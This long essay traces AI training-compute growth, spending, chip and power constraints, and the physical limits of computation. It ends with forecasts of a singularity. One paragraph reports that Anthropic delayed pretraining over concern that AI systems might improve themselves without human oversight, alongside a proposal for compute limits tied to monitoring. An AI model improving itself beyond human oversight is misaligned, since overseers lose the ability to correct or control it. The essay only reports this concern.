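| Lyzhov, 2018–2020 | more than 2 years | less than 6-fold |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 3,000-fold |

Compared with the last row, extending the 3.4-month trend from 2020 to 2025 would have given a figure about 65 times too high, and assuming that the stall would continue would have given one more than 500 times too low. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the 3.4-month trend and concluded that it could not last because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties. They were right about that rate, but they also thought a slowdown might already have begun, and growth has continued at fivefold a year well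 past 2022.

### The best models stopped being the largest

Recent figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, make the trend harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high.

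The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model was released in July 2025. A year of fivefold growth would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 25 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov cut the guess to about a quarter of that, but noted that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more.

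Overestimates exaggerate the growth rate only if they have grown over time. If every estimate since 2020 were four times too high, the trend line would be lower but just as steep. If only the newest estimates were four times too high, growth over six years would be about 4,000-fold instead of 16,000-fold. That is fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range of four to six.

The trend had shown earlier signs of breaking. Each new GPT model from OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI instead used less computation for GPT-5's first training stage than for its predecessor.

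In that first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors as the "loss." In the second, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as programming and mathematics and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models with almost the same loss. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

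Progress sped up at about the same time. The best score on Epoch AI's own version of the index rose by 6 points a year before companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works especially well because a computer can check the answers. Progress continued at the same rate on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

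### How much came from better algorithms

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure their contribution. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b.

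Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe. The average value of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

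By the same numbers, fivefold annual growth in computation, F, added 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to C each year, and algorithms added 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 a year by which the leading models actually improved. By this estimate, algorithms and computation had contributed about equally up to late 2025, a more even split than in Kaplan's account.

But the estimate is very uncertain, because k comes from just three families of four models each. The first two give algorithmic gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to 50-fold. The share of progress due to algorithms varies less, from 45% to two-thirds across the three families.

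Small experiments suggest much slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates even slower gains from the core learning method, about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the adoption of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

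Much of the gap may come from scale. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many methods work this way, part of what counts as algorithmic progress appeared only because companies were also paying for bigger runs. Patel and Han were also limited to testing published methods, while the leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

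### What a count of operations still measures

Training compute was a useful measure while companies improved models mostly by making them larger. It is now a poor one, because two models trained with the same number of operations can be years apart in ability, and because the count depends on how many bits the chips use for each number. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models halves the hardware but quarters the operations, because it also switches from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers, with which a chip does about half as many operations a second.

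The final run is also only part of what a company computes. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, which is why Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

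Under this formula, quadrupling the computing used for experiments, with the same researchers, makes progress 87% faster. The exponents are assumed rather than measured. But if the formula is roughly right, algorithmic progress also depends on buying chips, and a smaller final training run doesn't mean that a company needs less computing overall.

Company spending supports this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. So spending has grown rapidly even if the operation counts for individual models are wrong. Total spending on computing is now a better guide than those counts to how much effort companies are putting into scaling up, though it doesn't show how good their models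 are.

### How long the money can last

Exponential spending runs into the size of the economy quickly. If a cost C₀ grows by a factor r each year, it reaches a share s of world output Y after

ln(sY / C₀) / ln r years.

The table uses $120 trillion a year for world output and leaves out economic growth, which would add only a few months. It starts from an illustrative $1 billion training run.

| Share of world output | A $1 billion run, growing 3.5-fold a year | Anthropic's $40 billion a year, growing fourfold |
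|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 7.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 100% | 9.3 years | 5.8 years |

The starting cost matters little, since a run that costs $5 billion today would reach each share only about fifteen months earlier. The 100% mark is less than ten years away, whereas it was about half a century away in Moore's similar calculation for chip sales.

One company could conceivably spend one percent of world output, $1.2 trillion a year, on computing if its models earned more than they cost. Ten percent is hard to imagine unless the economy itself changes. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, training compute can grow only a little over 1.5-fold a year, mostly from better chips.

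Investors may stop sooner, and their total spending has been growing more slowly than the cost of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled in roughly the three years after GPT-4's release in 2023, growing about 1.6-fold a year. Training costs can grow faster than budgets for a while by taking up a larger share of them, but not indefinitely.

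### Chips, buildings and electricity

Growth in AI computing also depends on the supply of chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, their share of new computing power has to double every year.

That share is still small. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at best, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. At this rate, Grok 4's run would take 40,000 H100s a full year. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter, so supply can sometimes grow quickly. But customers using the models and researchers running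 experiments need the same chips.

In 2025, chipmakers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of the capacity to package it with processors, but not of the processors themselves. So some of the methods that manufacturers adopted when progress in shrinking transistors slowed have become bottlenecks.

Builders need about 2.1 years to finish a data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly as much power as a million American homes use. If training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, compute will multiply by 29 in that time and cost by 14. A company that wants to keep up with the trend has to commit the money long before it knows whether the last generation of models has paid off.

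The sites already planned suggest slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Under the same assumptions, a nine-month training run that started now and used the whole site would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 28 times Grok 4's total and close to the trend for September 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, so the computing power of the largest site would grow only about 2.2-fold a year. Companies could exceed that rate by training one model at several sites or by using numbers with fewer bits.

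### Arguments about growth to 2030

Epoch AI expects the trends in training compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. The argument is that these trends have continued despite several confident claims that they were ending, a single training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips, and AI companies' budgets are still growing three- or fourfold a year.

The power requirement makes it doubtful that training compute will keep growing fivefold a year until the end of 2030. Four more years at that rate would multiply training compute by 625, and a run on trend would then need more than 200 gigawatts, over two-fifths of average electricity use in the United States. This assumes that a run on all of Colossus 2, at about a gigawatt, is on trend today, and that chips do 30% more work per joule each year, roughly their pace since 2021. With 2.2-fold annual growth, the run would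 need about 8 gigawatts, which would still be a very large project, though short of a national one.

Even if growth slowed to 2.2-fold a year, training compute would double every ten or eleven months, while computing power per dollar takes 1.7 years to double. Growth in training compute would fall to the pace of chip improvement only when companies became unable or unwilling to keep increasing their spending.

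AI companies might decide to slow down before anything forces them to. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in capping loss, which could push companies toward smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that Anthropic had already postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks out of concern that AI systems might improve themselves without human oversight.

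## How far computation is from its physical limits

Physicists have calculated the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, the maximum speed of computation for a given amount of energy, and the maximum amount of information that fits in a given space. Today's machines fall short of these limits by factors ranging from about 10⁵ to 10³⁵. Conventional silicon chips will reach their own limits much sooner, because they have to switch reliably and send signals along wires.

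### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at absolute temperature T releases heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasing a memory cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so the information about its old value has to survive somewhere else. It usually ends up in the random motion of molecules. This raises their entropy by k ln 2, which produces kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov.

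In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must use this much energy. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations, so the inputs can't be worked out from an output of 0. If the four combinations are equally likely, AND loses about 1.2 bits on average.

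Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum. Physics World puts the energy of one switch in a modern chip at femtojoules, down from nanojoules for an old separate transistor. One femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) is about 350,000 times Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected estimates for several operations:

| Operation in a modern chip | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
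|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | about 210 million |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.7 billion |

Moving a bit usually costs much more than changing it, so better switches alone would save only part of the energy.

### Reversible computing

A computer can use less energy than Landauer's limit if it never discards information. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. The gate loses no information because all three inputs can be recovered from the outputs.

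Toffoli gates can perform any logical computation, but leftover bits would accumulate. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could copy its answer and then run the whole computation backward, returning the leftover bits to their starting values. In principle, each step draws energy from a store such as a battery and returns it afterward. Reversible computing therefore escapes Landauer's limit in theory.

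In practice, some energy is still lost. Every real computer makes errors, and removing an error is an erasure, which dissipates at least kT ln 2. Circuits also have to move charge gradually to recover its energy. When a circuit charges a wire abruptly, it loses about as much energy as the wire stores. Taking ten times as long to charge the wire cuts the loss roughly tenfold but slows the computer. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework their circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized.

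By 2014 researchers had built superconducting reversible circuits that used less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation at 4 kelvins. Markov judged that these circuits appeared unable to scale to useful sizes. He also noted that conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Making the logic reversible would not remove that loss, because wires and repeaters only pass information along.

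Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* is also skeptical of reversible computing, because the designs are more complicated and make error correction harder. It says the case for them is stronger in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of.

### A cold memory bit and its refrigerator

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits with less energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a memory bit made of a single whirlpool in a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy that physics allows. It works at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvins, where Landauer's limit is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules.

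But the refrigerator needs energy too. To remove one joule of heat at temperature T_c and release it into a room at temperature T_h, even a perfect refrigerator needs (T_h − T_c)/T_c joules of work. Between 4 kelvins and room temperature, that is more than 70 joules. The total energy for one flip is then

5 × kT_c ln 2 × (T_h/T_c) = 5 × kT_h ln 2.

The energy needed for cooling cancels the savings from running at a low temperature. Including that energy, the bit would use five times Landauer's limit at room temperature if the cooling were perfect, and no cold computer can erase a bit with less energy than the room-temperature limit.

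Amir reports that the refrigerator shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. If the claim leaves out cooling, a perfect refrigerator would cut the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and one that needed 500 joules for each joule removed would cut it to about 2,000-fold. Either would still be a large gain, but these figures are for a single memory bit. A working computer would also need long wires and control circuits, which account for much of the energy that chips use today.

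### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published a proof that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The maximum number of operations a second is therefore

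2E/πħ,

or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. As Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, specifies, E counts only energy above the system's lowest possible state.

This limit depends on the total energy a computer contains, not on how much of it becomes heat, so reversible computing does not raise it. Adding processors does not raise it either. If N gates share the energy equally, each runs at 1/N of the speed of a single gate using all of it, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

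By this formula, a transistor that put one femtojoule into each switch could switch in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Ho and colleagues use about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for real transistors, about 600 million times longer. Lloyd notes that single atoms and nuclei in quantum computers already switch as fast as their energy allows. They are still slow compared with the theoretical maximum, because almost all their energy remains in the form of mass.

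The corresponding limit on memory comes from Jacob Bekenstein's work of 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-liter sphere, with all its mass counted as energy, this gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus and hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, roughly five million gigabytes.

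### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined these ideas in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), so the Margolus–Levitin limit allows it 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd calculated its memory as about 2 × 10³¹ bits, the amount of information a liter of radiation with the same energy could hold. That is far below Bekenstein's bound, because radiation spread over a liter is much less compact than a black hole.

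The calculation assumes that someone can turn all of the laptop's matter into energy and still control it exactly. The laptop's contents would be at nearly 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's output, through the surface of a one-liter volume.

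Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each nucleus and computes through the electric and magnetic forces between particles. It could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat. To stay within one kilowatt, it could erase a bit in only about one of every 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the 10⁴⁰ figure also depends on almost perfect reversibility.

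No machine can exceed these limits, and Lloyd did not predict that any would reach them. He noted in 2000, however, that two more decades of exponential improvement would lead to computers that process information on the scale of individual atoms. In the early 2020s, Nvidia's H100 still used about 10,000 square nanometers of chip area per transistor, enough for tens of thousands of silicon atoms in a single layer.

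### How efficient can CMOS chips get?

Ho and colleagues calculated a much nearer limit, the number of calculations per joule that conventional CMOS chips could ever perform. They considered only digital chips that store information as electric charge and turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. The energy of one calculation is then

(energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

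They estimated a range for each term at the limit of what engineers could achieve:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit calculation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per calculation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

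The energy per switch is 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a chip has to keep its bits as well as change them. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. With a barrier of 40 kT, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. (Ho and colleagues give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but their ranges are too wide for this to matter.)

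The number of switches comes from the design of a simple multiplier. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at a time. The upper end of the range allows for control circuits. By a rough estimate, an H100 has ten times as many transistors per multiplication as the multiplication itself needs.

Voltage matters most for the wires, because their energy use depends on its square. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut that energy by a factor of 12, but would make circuits slower. In theory, transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts. But even at the ideal 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, a transistor at that voltage would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex circuits from such transistors.

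When every quantity is at the middle of its range, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per calculation. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations of values from the ranges and found a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit calculations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit calculations per joule. The simplest way to multiply two numbers takes a number of steps proportional to the square of their length, so a 16-bit multiplication should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Converted from 4-bit to 16-bit calculations on this basis, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues give even odds that efficiency will stop improving by the time it reaches that level.

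Newer chips are still far from this limit. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts. That is 1.6 times as many per joule as the H100, and it leaves room for another 130-fold improvement. But the 130-fold figure counts each 16-bit operation as 16 4-bit operations, and the B200 does only four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Measured in 4-bit operations, it is about 520-fold below the limit. The chips available in 2026 are therefore consistent with the forecast but cannot confirm it.

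The efficiency limit also puts a ceiling on how much computation a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, a dollar would buy about 11 times as much computation. If its efficiency also rose 207-fold, to the limit, a dollar would buy about 2,200 times as much, and further gains would require cheaper electricity. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years, the recent pace for AI chips, it would reach that ceiling in about 19 years.

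### A forecast that GPUs would level off

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when GPUs would reach a related limit. In their data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in performance. They extended both trends to assumed limits. Transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and about 3 nanometers. Designers could then add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, down to a minimum of about 600,000, near the lowest number ever used.

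Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected GPU performance to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit calculations a second. In their middle case, GPUs reach the limit on transistor size in 2030 and the limit on cores in 2033. They left out the specialized circuits that GPUs use for AI.

GPUs have already passed the lower end of that range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, on sale since January 2025, performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ such calculations a second. But it is only about a quarter faster than the RTX 4090 of 2022 and uses over a quarter more power, so it does no more calculations per joule. At the earlier pace of a doubling every two years, performance would have more than doubled in that time. So growth on this measure has slowed before the model's first limit, partly because chipmakers now devote more transistors to AI circuits.

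The model's size limit has a more basic flaw, which is that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the names of chip generations as transistor sizes because the two had shrunk together in the past. On imec's roadmap, the generation whose name corresponds to 0.7 nanometers is due around 2033, but its gates will be about 42 nanometers apart. When the names reach the supposed size of an atom, the transistors will still be many times larger. The model's dates might still be right, since the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projected in 2022 that shrinking would slow and level off around 2028. The model also leaves out stacking, the main way imec plans to continue progress after 2030.

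### Turning headroom into dates

Headroom is the factor by which a machine could still improve before it reached a limit. If improvement continues at a steady rate, the time left is

years left = log₂(headroom) × doubling time.

According to Ho and colleagues, the number of calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The table compares this later rate with the two-year doubling of Moore's law:

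| Limit and starting point | Headroom | Doublings | Years at 2 years each | Years at 2.7 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS efficiency, from the H100 | 207 | 7.7 | 15 | 21 |
| Landauer's limit, from a one-femtojoule switch | 350,000 | 18 | 37 | 50 |
| Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, from 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10²⁵ | 83 | 166 | 224 |
| Ultimate laptop, from 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 10³⁵ | 116 | about 230 | 314 |

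The headroom figures for Landauer's limit and the ultimate laptop agree with those in an October 2026 review by Volkan Gurses in MIT Technology Review. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) reports that Gurses found a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude in speed, which he considered the hardest to close, and less than six in energy. He also found that growth in computation per joule had begun to weaken, which would make the 2.7-year doubling time too short.

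If an estimate of a limit is wrong by a factor of ten, the date computing would reach that limit moves by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years at two years per doubling. This hardly matters for the ultimate laptop, because a doubling time of 2.7 years instead of two would delay its date by more than eighty years. It matters a lot for CMOS chips, whose efficiency would stop improving around 2043 at 2.7 years per doubling, because an error of one standard deviation in the limit would move that date to 2037 or 2050.

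The distant dates are useful for checking claims that computing is about to reach its physical limits. Even if improvement became four times as fast as Moore's law, the ultimate laptop would be almost sixty years away. But the dates are not really forecasts, because nobody can expect one doubling time to last for centuries. Lloyd calculated that making up forty orders of magnitude would take 250 years (Markov gives Lloyd's figure as 150), but called such an extrapolation "highly unlikely" to hold.

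### Why most limits are loose

Lloyd's limits are loose in Markov's sense, meaning that practical machines are so far from them that the limits don't constrain design. Engineering limits can be much closer, but designers often get around them, as when they printed features finer than the usual diffraction limit allows. In 2014 Markov contrasted the centuries of progress that Lloyd's limits would allow with the industry roadmap, which projected that Moore's law would last only another 10 to 20 years for technical and economic reasons.

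Markov considered one limit reasonably tight. David Fisher published it in 1988, and it comes from the time signals take to travel. On a flat chip, a signal can reach an area proportional to t² in t steps. Even if every processor in that area works for all t steps, together they perform at most about t³ operations. A task that needs T operations therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps, however many processors the chip has. In three dimensions, the minimum is about T^(1/4).

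For a task with 10¹² operations, a flat chip needs at least about 10,000 steps and a three-dimensional one about 1,000. Stacking layers therefore helps, but much less than the extra space suggests. The full gain also requires more layers for larger problems, because with a fixed number of layers the flat chip's limit still applies, apart from a constant factor.

Distance is already a problem in real chips. Markov reports that a clock cycle had become too short for a signal to cross the chip, and that 50 to 80% of the gates in fast chips only boosted signals. Designers can keep data close to where a program uses it, but some programs need data from everywhere.

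### Is silicon near its end, or computing?

Conventional silicon is arguably nearing an end state, on a timescale of decades. Its transistors are shrinking slowly, and its efficiency can probably improve a few hundredfold at most. That is a small fraction of the improvement since the 1980s, but even a 130-fold gain would let a data center do 130 times as much work on the same electricity.

Computation in general is far from an end state. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) reports that the easy gains from shrinking transistors have stalled, but that the laws of physics leave "plenty of room for improvement." Limits on computation per joule or per kilogram also do not stop companies from buying more machines. Gurses reports that six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their 2025 record.

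However, a distant limit is not evidence that progress will continue. Airplanes fly at less than a millionth of the speed of light, but that is no reason to expect them to get faster. Koomey sees room for improvement in switch size, software and system design, but thinks that using it will require changes in technology, organization and business models. To get past the CMOS limit, engineers would have to abandon at least one of the assumptions behind it, for instance by recovering the energy used in each switching operation. They have known since 1973 that this is possible in principle, but have not yet built a reversible computer that can replace an ordinary one.

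## Whether the trend leads to a decisive event

The physical limits leave room for decades of growth, but growth by itself does not lead to a decisive event. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by the same factor in every two-year period, so no date on its curve is special. Anyone who names a decisive date must also assume a ceiling, a threshold such as the computing power of a human brain, or feedback that makes growth speed itself up. A ceiling usually slows growth gradually, so forecasts of a sudden change rely on a threshold or on feedback.

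### Growth that becomes infinite

Feedback can turn ordinary growth into growth that reaches infinity on a particular date. In the first equation below, a quantity x grows in proportion to its size. In the second, it grows in proportion to the square of its size:

dx/dt = ax, which gives x = x₀e^(at)

dx/dt = ax², which gives x = x₀/(1 − ax₀t)

Here x₀ is the starting value. With x₀ = 1 and a = 0.1 a year, the two develop like this:

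| Year | dx/dt = ax | dx/dt = ax² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

The first quantity doubles every 6.9 years. The second doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so on. These periods add up to ten years, so the second quantity becomes infinite at year 10. Halfway to that date, the two differ by only about 20%, so rough data could fit either. A small error in a also moves the date, from year 10 to year 11 if a is 0.09 instead of 0.1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the date is only the latest point at which the equation could stop applying.

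In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted an equation very close to the second one to 24 estimates of world population, covering almost two thousand years. They reasoned that people who communicate can work together, so a larger population overcomes obstacles better and grows faster. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster did not believe this would literally happen and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

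The date has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The curve predicted about 27 billion for 2020, yet it had looked accurate for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the date. The article *End of the world in 2026?* finds that the data diverged from the curve only around 2000.

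The growth rate would have exposed the problem much earlier. The curve required population to grow by about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was back to about 1.5% by 1994. The feedback had therefore failed some thirty years before the total fell below the curve. The total took that long to fall behind because rapid growth in the 1960s had put it above the curve. *End of the world in 2026?* faults the model for leaving out finite resources, but growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children. The same article shows that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, so the data fixed the date only loosely.

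Epoch AI has also tried a curve of this kind, which reaches infinity on a finite date, on AI progress. It fitted that curve and seven others to early scores on each of four measures of AI ability, then checked how well they predicted later scores. On the three measures where progress had sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data up to April 2026 show a faster pace but not whether the pace will keep rising.

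### The computing power of a brain

Moravec and Kurzweil relied mainly on a threshold. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and calculated when a cheap computer would reach that speed.

Moravec started with the retina because engineers had written programs that do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

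Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶.

Both methods depend on debatable inputs. Few neurons fire 200 times a second for long, and the average is much lower. At 10 signals a second, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹⁵ operations a second. But if the chemistry inside each connection matters, a computer might need a thousand operations to imitate one signal, which would raise the original count to 2 × 10¹⁹.

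If AI chips keep doubling at their recent pace of once every 1.7 years, a tenfold change in the estimate moves the date by 5.6 years. The table starts from Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025, when $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | about 2024 |
| Kurzweil's method with 10 signals a second | 10¹⁵ | about 2030 |
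| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | about 2036 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2037 |
| Kurzweil's 2001 count, 1,000 operations per signal | 2 × 10¹⁹ | about 2054 |

The date when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain has can fall anywhere in a thirty-year period, even if everyone agrees on the price of computing, because estimates of the brain's power differ so much. On trend, $1,000 buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the end of 2026. That equals two or three human brains by Moravec's estimate and a little over 1% of one by Kurzweil's from 2001. A slower trend spreads the dates further apart. At the rate GPUs improved from 2015 to 2022, the computing power in Kurzweil's 2001 estimate would cost $1,000 in about 2051.

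Moravec's hardware forecast was good, since cheap computers with the power he estimated humanlike robots would need arrived in the 2020s. Even measured by stricter 32-bit arithmetic, a 2022 gaming card delivered about half of his estimate per $1,000.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and to show this by passing the Turing test, in which judges hold written conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that he set detailed rules for the test in 2002, which makes this forecast unusually easy to score. He expects the singularity by 2045, with people merging with AI through brain implants that have millions of channels.

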